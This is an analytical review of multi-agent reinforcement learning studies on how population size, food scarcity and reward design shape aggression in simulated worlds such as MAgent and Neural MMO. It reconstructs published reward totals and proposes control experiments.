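The team started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The numbers of both species rose and fell in regular cycles. Many prey feed a growing number of predators, which then eat the prey faster than they can breed. The predators starve, and the prey recover. Biologists have described such cycles since the 1920s with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For *p* prey and *q* predators,

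$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha - \beta q, \qquad \frac{1}{q}\frac{dq}{dt} = \delta p - \gamma$$

Here α is the prey's birth rate, β is the rate at which each predator removes prey, δ is the predator growth that each prey animal makes possible, and γ is the rate at which predators die without food. The predator population peaks a quarter of a cycle after the prey population. Both populations stay constant only when *q* = α/β and *p* = γ/δ.

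Yang, Yu and colleagues fitted the equations to runs with two different birth rates for the prey. They do not give the balance points, but these follow from the fitted values:

| Birth rate of prey in the simulation | 0.006 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.0067 | 0.0086 |
| Fitted β | 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.57 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted δ | 6.11 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted γ | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Predators at balance | about 17,900 | about 24,100 |
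| Prey at balance | about 1,600 | about 1,300 |
| Prey per predator | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Prey that breed faster (a higher α) are a richer food supply, but in the equations they increase the number of predators and leave the number of prey unchanged, so each predator has fewer prey. When agents can reproduce and starve, a designer who adds food may therefore get a larger population rather than a better-fed one. The designer sets the amount of food per agent at the start of an episode of Gather, but does not set it when births and deaths change the population.

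The equations also show why density matters more than total numbers in such a world. The terms with β and δ stand for meetings between predators and prey. If the map had twice the area but the same number of prey, a predator would meet prey half as often, so β and δ would both halve. The populations would then balance with twice as many of each species, at the same density as before.

Yang, Yu and colleagues tested whether the cycles depend on learning by moving predators trained at the lower birth rate to the higher one. Predators that kept learning adapted, and the cycles continued. When the team switched learning off, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit. The test shows that these predators had to keep learning to cope with a change in their food supply. The team went further and concluded that individual intelligence is the key to the cycles, which is too strong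 as a general claim because the Lotka–Volterra equations produce cycles without any learning.

### Grouping when the food changes

In a second experiment, Yang, Yu and colleagues made the predators immortal, which kept their number fixed. They supplied two kinds of prey: "sheep", which only a group can catch, and "rabbits", which a single predator can catch. Whenever one kind ran low, they added the other.

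Soon after rabbits arrived, the share of predators in groups dropped almost to zero. It rose a little as the rabbits ran out, then jumped when sheep appeared. The pattern was similar with 10,000 predators and with two million on a map with 100 times the area, where density was only twice as high. The kind of food therefore had a large effect on cooperation, while the number of agents had little visible effect.

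Only the grouping experiment had two million predators. The runs that produced the cycles started with 15,000 animals in total. The designers also decided in advance that catching sheep requires a group, so it is unsurprising that groups form when sheep are the only prey. The predators had to learn when to join a group and when to leave it.

### When the prey learn too

Prey that wander at random are easy to catch once there are enough of them. Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020) trained both predators and prey in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*. A predator earns 1 point for catching a prey animal, and the prey animal loses 1. Unlike the earlier predators, these agents have a memory, so they can act on things they can no longer see. Training started with 1,000 of each species on a 600-by-600 grid that wraps around at the edges.

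The predator and prey populations cycled even when the agents acted at random, but learning made the cycles much smaller and more regular. With trained agents, the populations peaked at about 1,200 predators and 800 prey. With random agents, the prey often stayed close to zero for a long time. Yamada and colleagues explain the random agents' cycles by density. Once prey fill most of the map, even a predator with no skill catches them, and once prey become rare, the predators starve.

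A second set of trained networks gave a different result under the same rules. The populations cycled for about 10,000 steps and then settled at constant levels. Yamada and colleagues could not say which networks were better trained. Two training runs can lead to different population dynamics, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from a single run.

In another version, agents had to come near a partner to reproduce, and earned 4 points for doing so. Prey then had to balance mating against the danger of being caught. The population cycles of trained agents shrank over time. Random agents produced no cycles, because once their predators became few, they rarely met to reproduce and their numbers stayed low.

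Yamada and colleagues also let the agents' bodies evolve. Predators could inherit a stronger attack, and prey could inherit more resistance to it. After 200,000 steps, agents that learned had an average attack strength of about 5 and an average resistance of about 5.5, while both averages were about 3.5 among agents that acted at random. Learning sped up the arms race, probably because trained predators and prey put each other under more pressure.

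Predation is aggression in the sense that it removes another agent from the world, but the predator also eats its victim. An agent that kills in Gather gets no food from the kill and can gain only by having one less rival. More potential victims mean more food for a predator but less for an agent in Gather, so the predator results are weak evidence of how rivals behave when their numbers grow.

### MAgent as a test for algorithms

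Most researchers who use MAgent now want to know which learning method scores highest. *SEA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Gather and three other worlds to test a way for agents to share information about their surroundings. It describes Gather as having hundreds of agents and thousands of pieces of food, so there are several pieces per agent at the start. *NVIF* (Chai, Zhu and Zhao, 2022) uses two MAgent tasks to test a communication method, and treats the agents as fully cooperative.

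In *SCoUT* (March 2026), Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues used MAgent's Battle world, where two teams try to destroy each other. Their agents learn when to send a message and to whom. The researchers trained separate teams of 20, 64, 81 and 100 agents and tested each on 20 random starts. These teams won every battle and eliminated 95 to 99 per cent of their opponents on average, while independent Q-learners won none. They eliminated half the opposing team in 24 steps with 20 agents on each side, and in 31 steps with 100.

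This work carefully studies large populations of fighting agents and counts their kills, but it does not help explain why agents fight, because they are rewarded directly for killing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, an agent earns 5 points for killing an opponent, as much as an agent in Gather earns for eating. Battle has no food, and a team that left its opponents alone would miss the main reward.

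## 2018: The comparison of 230 agents with 630

Khan and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used MAgent to build a world called Survival, which, unlike Battle, has food. They ran it with 230 and with 630 agents to show that their training algorithm could handle large populations, and they describe the fighting in only a few sentences. Their figures are still useful because few other experiments from this period changed the number of learning agents so much and also counted the dead.

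### The Survival task

All 160 pieces of food lie at the centre of the map, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Each agent sees the cells around it and receives its identity number, its last action, its last reward and its position on the map. These extra inputs and the 23 possible actions match an example in MAgent's *Get started*, the guide to the original software, so Khan and colleagues probably built the task from that example.

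| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a piece of food | +5 |
| Attacking another agent as part of a group | +1 |
| Attacking another agent alone | −0.1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

This list comes from the appendix. In the main text, Khan and colleagues first write that agents get a reward for killing, smaller than the one for eating, then that killing brings a small negative reward. These statements can both be true if the first is about group attacks and the second about lone ones. In the list, however, the points are for attacking, whether or not the victim dies.

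Khan and colleagues don't define a group. The MAgent guide has a sample rule that gives two tigers 1 point each if they attack the same deer at the same moment. The bonus in Survival probably works like this, with agents in place of both tigers and deer.

### How one policy learns from every agent

The algorithm, Distributed Multi-Agent Policy Gradient (DiMA-PG), assumes that good policies for similar agents are close to one another, so that a single policy can serve everyone. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the shared network. Let *L*ₙ(θ, θₙ) be the average return of agent *n* when it uses its own version θₙ and all the others use θ. One round of training goes like this:

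1. All the agents play with the shared policy θ.
2. Agent *n* makes a private copy and adjusts it to raise its own return, while the others keep θ. Three small adjustments worked well for most tasks.
3. The agents play again, with agent *n* using its private copy θₙ and the others using θ.
4. The algorithm estimates how to change θ so that agent *n* would do better after a private adjustment of this kind.
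5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other agents, adds up the changes and moves θ a little in the combined direction.
6. It discards the private copies and starts the next round from the new θ.

In symbols, a private adjustment and the shared update are

$$\theta_n \leftarrow \theta_n + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_n} L_n(\theta, \theta_n), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\, \nabla_{\theta} \sum_{n} L_n(\theta, \theta_n)$$

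where each private copy starts at θ, ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, α is 0.01 and ε is 0.05. Because the others keep θ during step 2, agent *n* briefly faces a world that doesn't change as it learns. This is expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 25 games for each estimate, which for 630 agents would mean 15,750 games with private copies in every round.

The method resembles model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps. In meta-learning the adapted copy does the task, whereas in Survival every agent uses the shared policy θ after training. Agents can still behave differently because they observe different things. The policy network is small, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

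Khan and colleagues checked on another task whether the private copies would have done better than the shared policy. In that task, agents spread out to cover a set of goals without colliding. With three agents, the worst-off agent averaged −34.8 points under the shared policy and −37.2 with private copies. With ten agents, the figures were −8 and −8.5. But those agents had largely the same interests, since their reward depended on how well the group covered the goals. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the check in Survival, where a change that helps one agent can kill another.

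### Survivors, food left and reward

The published results are averages over 100 games played after training. Deaths and food per agent follow from the other figures.

| | 230 agents | 630 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 227 | 490 |
| Deaths | 3 (1.3%) | 140 (22%) |
| Food left | 0 | 0 |
| "Average reward" after training | 946 | 674 |
| Reward before training | −1,530 | −3,800 |
| Pieces of food per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |

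In two places the text gives the smaller population as 225, which must be a slip, because 227 agents survived.

Khan and colleagues report that agents in the smaller population gathered food and did not kill one another. In the larger population, agents near the food rushed in to eat, while those farther away, near the walls, formed teams and attacked. They suggest that agents go for food when they can see it and form groups to attack others when they can't. They illustrate this with snapshots of the trained agents, but give no count of attacks at different distances from the food.

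Despite the name of the task, agents don't need food to survive. There are only 160 pieces, so at least 330 of the 490 survivors in the larger population lasted all 200 steps without eating a whole one. Starvation therefore can't explain the 140 deaths, and attacks are the only cause of death the rules list. Food only earns agents 5 points, so they aren't hungry in the way that a trout or one of Yang, Yu and colleagues' predators is.

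The number of survivors is a crude measure of aggression, because it leaves out attacks that don't kill. It is also hard to interpret without the number from before training, and Khan and colleagues give only the reward from those games. An untrained network chooses more or less at random, and 8 of its 23 actions are attacks, so many agents may have died before training too. The 140 deaths might be more than before training, which would suggest that the agents learned to kill, or fewer, which would suggest that they learned to stop killing, but less completely than the smaller population.

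"Food left" is zero in both populations, so it cannot show which one gathered better. The time when the food ran out would be more useful. Once the food is gone, an agent can gain points only by joining a group attack, however close to the centre it is. Fighting then has nothing to do with food, but the published figures don't separate it from earlier fighting.

### Totals, not averages

Khan and colleagues describe the reward as an average over agents, but the figures are too large for that. An agent that took part in a group attack on all 200 steps would earn 200 points, if each attack is rewarded once. Food adds an average of 3.5 points per agent in the smaller population, which still leaves the total far below 946. An agent that attacked alone on every step and died at the end would lose 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 points, so an average of −1,530 per agent is also impossible.

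The figures make sense as totals for the whole population. Dividing the rewards before training by the number of agents gives −6.7 points per agent for the smaller population and −6.0 for the larger. These two averages should be similar, because untrained agents behave in much the same way however many there are. After training, the averages are 4.1 and 1.1 points per agent.

In Survival, agents probably lose 0.1 points for every attack, even on an empty cell. MAgent's standard attack penalty works this way, and the untrained totals are consistent with it. An agent acting at random attacks about 70 times in 200 steps, so one that survives would lose about 7 points by attacking and 2 from the step penalty. Early deaths and a little food could easily reduce that loss to between 6 and 7 points. If agents lost 0.1 points only when they hit another agent, each would lose at most 3 points from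 the step penalty and dying, and would need more than 30 lone hits to reach −6. Nearly half of an agent's attacks would have to hit someone, which would take an extremely crowded map.

### Rebuilding the totals

This breakdown of the totals is a reconstruction from Khan and colleagues' list of rewards and their counts of survivors and food, since they do not give one. It assumes that agents stop receiving the step penalty when they die, as they would if the simulator removes them. It includes ranges because the victims could have died at any point between the start and the end.

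| Source of points | 230 agents | 630 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Food (160 × 5) | +800 | +800 |
| Deaths | −3 | −140 |
| Step penalty | −454 to −460 | −980 to −1,260 |
| Total without attacks | 337 to 343 | −600 to −320 |
| Published total | 946 | 674 |
| Missing points | 603 to 609 | 994 to 1,274 |

The reconstruction falls about 600 points short in the smaller population and about 1,000 or more short in the larger. These are minimum figures, because lone attacks would lower the total further. Discounting can't explain the gap in the smaller population either, because it only reduces the value of later rewards, and the food is worth no more than 800 before discounting.

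Group attacks are the only other source of points on the published list. Another possibility is a reward that Khan and colleagues left out. In the default version of Gather, an agent must hit a piece of food five times before eating it and gets 0.5 points for each hit. Survival is similar to Gather, and its agents can attack any "entity" next to them, which could include food. The amounts that these sources could supply are:

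| Possible source | 230 agents | 630 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting food, as in default Gather | 400 | 400 |
| Group attacks, two attackers per death, one hit each | 6 | 280 |
| Group attacks, eight attackers per death, one hit each | 24 | 1,120 |

At most eight attackers can surround a victim and reach it from neighbouring cells. If a single hit kills, as in Gather, both sources together provide at most 424 points in the smaller population, well short of 603. Only three agents died, so a bonus for each kill could not make up the difference, and something else must have happened in the supposedly peaceful population.

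Victims may have survived several hits, which would have let agents collect the group bonus repeatedly without killing anyone. In the Battle world that Vora and colleagues used, for example, an agent has 10 health points, loses 2 when hit and recovers 0.1 per step. If all the missing points came from group attacks, each agent in the smaller population made about 2.6 such attacks per game, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 in the larger. The smaller population would then have been slightly more aggressive, and deaths would have differed only because its attacks seldom killed.

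Alternatively, food may have been worth more than the list suggests. An extra 3.8 points per piece would explain the smaller population's total without any group attacks. In the larger population, the same extra would leave roughly 390 to 670 points unexplained, equivalent to about three to five group attacks per death. This explanation fits the published description better because group attacks would be common only in the larger population. But Gather's default rewards for hitting food add only 2.5 points per piece, or 2 after the attack penalty, so the explanation requires a rule that awards more points for food than Gather's does.

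The published totals don't show which of these readings is right. A count of attacks in each population would, and it would also show whether the main result is about fighting or only about deaths.

### Fighting away from the food

Khan and colleagues saw the teams form near the wall, which suggests that agents did not attack to have the food to themselves. If they had, the best victims would have been rivals standing next to the food, as in the calculation for Gather. An agent that kills its neighbour near the wall removes only one of hundreds of competitors for food that it may never reach.

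The group bonus explains those attacks more simply. An agent that reaches the centre too late gets no food, but it can still earn a point by helping to attack someone nearby. The bonus was the same in both populations, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but it may do so in combination with scarcity. The food averages 3.5 points per agent with 230 agents and 1.3 with 630, so going to the centre is worth about three and a half group attacks in the smaller population but little more than one in the larger. Among the predators that Yang, Yu and colleagues studied, what a group could earn also explained group formation better than the number of agents did.

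On this account, scarcity matters because it makes food a poor alternative to the fixed reward for attacking, not because rivals must die for an agent to eat. A weakness of the account is that an agent may have time in a 200-step episode both to eat and to join group attacks, so the smaller population also had good reason to attack once the food was gone. Either the agents didn't learn to do so, or they did and their victims survived.

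It is less clear that the distant agents attacked because they couldn't see food. The food is always at the centre, and every agent receives its own position, so the network can learn which way to go from anywhere on the map. An agent near the wall may have learned where the food is and still do better by attacking, because the crowd ahead of it will finish the food first. According to Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts*, MAgent also has an optional minimap mode, which gives agents coarse maps of how densely agents occupy each part of the world. With these maps, a distant agent could learn to attack when there is a crowd at the centre, even with no food in view. Khan and colleagues do not mention using this mode.

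### Whose losses the training counts

Khan and colleagues call the problem collaborative and say they aim to raise the sum of all the agents' returns. If training did raise that sum, only group attacks would be worthwhile, not fights over food. The formula for updating the policy determines whether it did.

When all the agents share a policy θ, the direction that raises their summed return fastest is

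$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n R_n\Big] = \sum_m \sum_n \mathbb{E}\big[\, R_n\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_m) \,\big]$$

Here *R*ₙ is the return of agent *n*, and π_θ(τₘ) is the probability that the policy gives to the actions of agent *m* during the game. Each term makes the actions of *m* more likely if *n* did well and less likely if *n* did badly. The terms in which *m* and *n* are different agents would make a killer's policy respond to its victim's loss.

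The formula in Khan and colleagues has a different form. For agent *n* it is the average of

$$L_n\,\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_n}(\tau_n') + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_n)\,\big]$$

where τₙ is the agent's record from the games in step 1, τₙ′ is its record from the games in step 3, and *L*ₙ is its return in step 3. The first term links that return to the agent's private policy θₙ, which nobody else uses. No term links it to the actions of an agent that attacked *n* in the same games. Khan and colleagues do include the other agents' actions in their definition of a record, so the second term might cover what others did in step 1. But *L*ₙ comes from step 3, so that term would still not blame an attacker for the harm done there.

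Suppose agent A kills agent B and eats the food that B was about to eat. A gains 5 points for the food and loses 0.1 for the attack, a net gain of 4.9. B loses 1 point for dying and the 5 it would have gained, or 6 in all. The population is 1.1 points worse off. An update based on the sum would make the attack less likely, but one based on each agent's own return would make it more likely, because A gained from it. B's loss would only make B's own actions less likely, such as walking up to A. Since both agents use the same network, it would learn to attack neighbours and also to avoid them.

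Taken as written, then, the training is much more selfish than the stated goal, and fights over food remain possible. (The program that Khan and colleagues ran may differ from the formula in the paper, and they mention using approximations for some of the derivatives.)

Even training that did maximise the sum would not guarantee peace. If all 630 agents had survived and eaten all the food, the listed rewards would have totalled 800 − 1,260 = −460 points. The actual total was 674. If each piece of food was worth an extra 3.8 points, the peaceful total would have been about 150, still far below 674. Fighting therefore seems to have raised the score the agents were supposed to maximise.

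The step penalty also creates an incentive to kill, because an agent that dies stops losing 0.01 points per step. If later rewards are not discounted, a lone kill with more than 110 steps left raises the agents' total reward even without the group bonus, as long as others eat the food that the victim would have eaten. The avoided penalties then exceed the 1.1 points lost through the attack and the death. With a discount factor of 0.99 they cannot, because the step penalties for a whole episode are worth only about 0.87 points at the start.

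### What changed along with the number of agents

Going from 230 to 630 agents with the same 160 pieces of food multiplies the population by 2.7 and divides the food per agent by the same factor. Khan and colleagues don't give the size of the map. If it stayed the same, density also rose by a factor of 2.7. If they enlarged the map to keep density constant, the average agent started about 1.7 times as far from the food. Either way, the comparison changes at least three things at once.

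On a map of fixed size, adding agents does not change their average distance to the centre, but it does mean that more agents are closer to the food than any given agent. Suppose that agents start evenly spread over a disc around the food and each of the nearest 160 gets one piece. With 230 agents, everyone within 83 per cent of the disc's radius eats, compared with only those within 50 per cent when there are 630. An agent three-quarters of the way out would therefore eat in the smaller population but not in the larger.

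Crowding also makes attacks easier. If agents were scattered at random and attacked blindly at the same rate in both populations, each would be hit 2.7 times as often in the denser one. A group attack needs two attackers beside the same victim, and the chance of finding such a pair grows with the square of the density, so it would be about 7.5 times as high. The actual death rate rose 17-fold, from 1.3 to 22 per cent. In this simple model, crowding without a change in behaviour therefore doesn't explain the full increase. However, agents rushing to a central pile of food are not scattered at random, so the model may underestimate the effect of crowding.

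A comparison of two population sizes also can't show whether deaths peak at a size between them, as the fish experiments would suggest. A population of about 320, with two agents per piece of food, would be especially informative.

It isn't clear how much the result depends on chance. Khan and colleagues averaged five training runs for the task with goals but mention no repeats for Survival, so the hundred games may all come from one trained network. They also didn't compare their algorithm with any others on Survival, because they found it infeasible to train the ones they had used in their other tests.

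### Experiments that would separate the explanations

MAgent lets a designer change the rewards, the map and the damage done by an attack, so most of the missing controls need only different settings:

| Experiment | Agents | Food | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group bonus | 630 | 160 | Reward for joint attacks |
| Add food until each agent has as much as in the small population | 630 | 438 | Scarcity |
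| Remove food until each agent has as little as in the large population | 230 | 58 | Scarcity without added crowding |
| Shrink the map to 37% of its area | 230 | 160 | Density |
| Join three copies of the small world | 690 | 480, in three piles | Population size |

Removing the bonus is the most important of these. An attack would then only lose an agent 0.1 points. If the distant agents stopped attacking, the designers' rewards would explain their behaviour, and the result would reveal little about competition for food. If deaths stayed near 22 per cent, food or self-defence would be a better explanation.

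The two changes in food are best tested together. If scarcity causes the fighting, 630 agents with plenty of food should be peaceful, and 230 with little food should fight. Extra food at the centre would take up more room, so some agents would start nearer to it, but this difference matters less than those in the original comparison.

In the last experiment, each agent starts with the same density, food per agent and distance to the nearest pile as in the original world. The only differences are the larger total population and some movement across the borders between copies of that world. If the death rate stayed at about 1 per cent, population size alone would not be the cause. Vora and colleagues similarly kept density roughly constant when they enlarged Battle, using a 40-by-40-cell map for two teams of 64 and a 50-by-50-cell map for two teams of 100. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior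 in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* later made the constant-density comparison for competition over food, using evolved agents.

Without any new training, a researcher could also test each policy in the other population, putting the one trained with 630 agents into the world with 230 and vice versa. If the policy trained with 630 killed few agents in the smaller population, the killing would depend more on current conditions than on what the agents had learned. If it kept killing, training in a crowd would have produced a lasting habit of attack.

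All these experiments should report attacks and encounters as well as deaths, with the time and place of each attack. They should also state how many hits it takes to kill, because that can change the results. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, when a hit took half of a victim's health instead of killing it, agents attacked less often, a smaller share of attacks killed, and the population grew. Halving the damage again made little further difference. Each setting had four separate runs, which gives some protection against a single unusual result.

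*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 predators on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, each with several amounts of prey. This design, which Survival lacks, lets a researcher compare group sizes with the same amount of prey, or amounts of prey with the same group size. The predators earned 5 points for a capture and lost 0.01 per step, much like the agents in Survival. In another version, they could add new members by losing 10 points, and they learned to form larger groups when prey was plentiful. The experiment measured the groups' total return, not aggression. Because all the groups hunted on the same grid, it also does not separate the effect of the number of predators from the effect of their density.

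### The nearest thing to a replication

No one appears to have published a replication of the 230-to-630 comparison. Researchers have used similar worlds to compare algorithms, but usually with one population size or with different rewards, as in the jungle world in *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

The closest related evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained 495 agents in Gather with 1,847 pieces of food, the default numbers. There were 3.7 pieces per agent, more than five times as many as in the smaller population of Survival. Agents trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, still killed one another while collecting food at the centre of the map, and most of those in the centre died. Li and colleagues attribute the killing to the agents' attempts to monopolise the food.

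Gather has no group bonus, so its agents had no reason to attack far from food, and they fought near it. This fits the idea that the bonus drew the attacks in Survival out towards the walls. It also shows that a generous average supply does not prevent fights over particular pieces of food. But the two worlds differ in their rules, training methods and food supply, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

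Li and colleagues also found that, in Gather, agents using their method for sharing information about their surroundings gathered more food than A2C agents, with the same population and the same food. Some independent learners became passive and avoided the competition instead of fighting. A different training algorithm might therefore have changed the number of survivors in Survival, even with the same number of agents.

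## From 2019: Neural MMO and how larger populations use space

In Neural MMO, agents earn reward only for staying alive, and they die if they stop eating, whereas the agents in Khan and colleagues' world could last a whole episode without food. Joseph Suarez began the platform at OpenAI and continued it at MIT, modeling it on massively multiplayer online games, in which large numbers of players share one lasting world. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them. They found that larger populations spread over more of the map. They did not compare how often agents attacked at each population size, though a later version of the platform counts kills.

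### Attacking as a way of feeding

The world is a grid whose tiles include grass, forest, stone and water. A new agent appears at the edge with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit of food and one of water per step. It loses 1 health per step when it is out of food and another 1 when it is out of water, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after 37 steps. Moving next to a water tile restores 5 units of water, and the tile never runs out. Moving onto a forest tile gives 5 units of food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each step.

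A stripped forest tile takes 40 steps on average to grow back. If an agent eats from it as soon as it regrows, the tile yields 5/40 = 0.125 units of food per step. Each agent burns 1 unit per step, so it needs at least eight forest tiles, and 128 agents need about a thousand. Unlike in the commons game, stripped tiles always grow back eventually, so the agents can run short of food but cannot destroy the supply.

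At every step an agent chooses one movement and one of three attacks:

| Attack | Reach | Damage | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 1 tile | 10 | None |
| Range | 1–2 tiles | 2 | None |
| Mage | 1–3 tiles | 1 | Freezes the target for two steps |

Each point of damage takes one unit of food and one of water from the victim and gives them to the attacker. A melee hit kills an agent at full health and, in one step, brings in as much food as two forest tiles and as much water as two visits to water. Suppose an agent has 5 units each of food and water left and none in reach. It will live for 10 more steps, 5 until its supplies run out and 5 while it loses 2 health per step. One melee hit on a well-supplied neighbour extends its life by another 10 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Suarez and colleagues used, its return rises from 9.6 to 18.2. An agent with plenty of forest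 and water nearby gains much less, because extra supplies lengthen its life only if the agent would otherwise have run out.

In this respect Neural MMO is closer to PolyWorld than to Gather, because each additional agent is both a competitor and a possible meal.

Agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive and nothing for a hit or a kill, so the reward does not directly encourage aggression as it does in Khan and colleagues' world. The designers still wanted agents to fight, so they made the theft of food and water part of the world's rules, describing it as an incentive to engage in combat.

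The agents also had limited choice about fighting. The published list of movements includes staying still, but the list of attacks has no option not to attack. If the program follows the list, an agent next to another will attack regardless of what it has learned (new agents are immune for their first 15 steps). In the main experiments, the program also picked the target, always the agent with the lowest health. The agents could learn which attack to use and how close to get, but a count of their attacks would partly measure how often they met.

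### Merging the worlds to compare the agents

For the main comparison, Suarez and colleagues raised the number of agents and the number of separately trained networks together:

| Most agents in one world | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained populations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A "population" here means a group of agents that share one network. Each experiment ran in 100 worlds at once, and each world had its own cap, drawn at random between 1 and the maximum.

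Average lifetime is an imperfect measure of an agent's skill, even though it is what the agents learn to increase, because it depends just as much on the other agents. Living for 100 steps among a few poor foragers may take less skill than living for 60 among a hundred good ones. Average lifetime can even fall when every agent improves, if they have all become better at killing.

In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) compare two hand-written programs, a forager and a fighter. Both search for food and water in the same way, but the fighter can also attack agents that look weaker and flee from stronger ones. On small maps, foragers lived for 252 steps on average among copies of themselves, and fighters lived for 77 among copies of themselves. But in tournaments that mixed different programs, the fighter had a skill rating of 1,500 and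 the forager 900, on a scale where a lead of 100 means winning 95 per cent of the time. The foragers are like the doves in the hawk-dove game, which do well among themselves and badly against hawks.

The 2019 team solved the problem by borrowing a practice from online games, whose operators sometimes merge several servers into one. They put the populations from two experiments in the same world under a single cap, so that all the agents faced the same food supply and rivals, and compared how long they lived. The team repeated this with different caps, and agents from the larger setting outlived those from the smaller one every time.

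More training does not explain the result, because each population learned from the same number of lifetimes. Those in the larger settings also learned from smaller batches of experience, which should have been a handicap. The variety of opponents might explain the result, because agents trained with a cap of 16 had met only copies of themselves, while those trained with a cap of 128 had met seven other networks. A merged world contains many unfamiliar agents, so the second group was better prepared for it, regardless of any effect of population size.

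The team also found that populations trained with combat easily beat those trained only to forage when both could fight. The foragers had never had a reason to avoid neighbours that could kill them with one hit. This result shows that the agents learned something useful about fighting, but not that larger populations fight more. An agent can win one of these tournaments by finding food sooner as well as by killing.

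### Spreading out and splitting up

Suarez and colleagues then varied the number of agents and the number of populations separately, on one fixed map. When there were more agents, they covered more of the map. The first arrivals strip the forest near the edge, so the others have to go farther in to eat.

With more populations, the agents divided up the map. A single population tended to wear one deep path into the interior, while eight populations made many shallower paths, each into a different region. According to the paper, agents with the same network cannot outcompete one another, so each population looks for an area that can feed all its members. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports that 32 populations used up the distinct ways of exploring the map.

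Researchers comparing large and small populations in other studies could easily confuse these two effects. Adding agents should lead to wider exploration when they share a network, and agents with their own networks should also settle in different places.

Wider exploration also makes the agents less crowded. If 128 agents spread evenly over a map of 80 by 80 tiles, each has about 4.5 others in its view of 15 by 15 tiles. If they all stay in a quarter of the map, each has about 18. The density over the whole map is the same in both cases, but the crowded agents have about four times as many possible victims within reach. A large population that spreads out may therefore have fewer fights than its density would suggest.

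The team had some direct evidence that agents avoid one another. The network that estimates an agent's future reward in effect predicts how long the agent will live, so the researchers placed an imaginary second agent on each visible tile and recorded how the prediction changed. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, agents learned a "bull's eye" pattern of avoidance after a few minutes of training. In preliminary runs where agents chose their own targets, the predictions were instead high when another agent stood within attack range, as one would expect if agents had learned to treat neighbours as food. However, the team calls these policies noisy.

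The clear division of the map depended on making conflict unattractive. Suarez and colleagues say that clean results require a world where meeting other agents is unfavourable, and they ensured this when they measured exploration. Where agents had mixed incentives to fight, the regions were much less distinct. Agents in the commons game held territory by tagging intruders, whereas these agents mostly kept apart by going elsewhere, which makes sense only if there is food elsewhere.

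The link between population size and exploration was also weaker when the team trained agents on many random maps. Populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored well, probably because an agent that starts in unfamiliar terrain has to search for food even without rivals. Agents from the larger populations still won the tournaments, so exploring more cannot be their only advantage.

The 2021 study repeated the comparison without combat, using caps of 4, 32 and 256:

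| Cap during training | 4 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from starting point (tiles) | 7.7 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Average lifetime (steps) | 89 | 144 | 227 |

Agents could not attack each other, so competition for food is enough to make them explore. Agents trained in small populations had learned to live off the area where they started, and when the researchers raised the population cap, they crowded together there and starved. The experiment does not separate the effect of population size from the effects of crowding or food per agent.

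### How often agents killed on small and large maps

From version 1.3, agents received −1 on dying and 0 at every other step. This looks like a different goal but is the same one. For an agent that dies after *T* steps, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{alive}} = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{death}} = -\gamma^T$$

so the first equals (1 + *G*_death)/(1 − γ), and any policy that raises one raises the other. The discount factor made more difference. Version 1.3 lowered it from 0.99 to 0.95, which cuts the weight of a death 100 steps away from 37 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

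In the 2021 experiments, agents rewarded only for their own survival learned to forage and explore, and then to fight. Their average lifetime fell as they learned to fight, even though each had become more capable. Finally, they learned to target computer-controlled characters that don't fight back and drop armour when they die. On small maps, agents that could fight made one another's lives much shorter. They lived for 52 steps on average, compared with 132 for agents trained without combat.

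The published kill counts imply that nearly all of those deaths were killings. Every kill is some agent's death, so the average number of kills per agent cannot be much more than 1, and on small maps it was 1.00.

Suarez and colleagues also tested agents trained on small maps (128 by 128 tiles, at most 256 agents) on large ones (1,024 by 1,024 tiles, at most 1,024 agents), and the other way round. Nobody made this kind of swap for the populations of 230 and 630. The last column below follows from the two before it:

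| Trained on | Tested on | Average lifetime | Kills per agent | Kills per 100 steps of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maps | Small maps | 52 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Small maps | Large maps | 73 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Large maps | Large maps | 57 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| Large maps | Small maps | 35 | 1.01 | 2.9 |

Kills per agent are close to their ceiling in every row and hardly vary, so the kill rate per step is more informative. With each policy, agents killed 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast on small maps as on large ones. Each policy was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the conditions, not from what the agents had learned.

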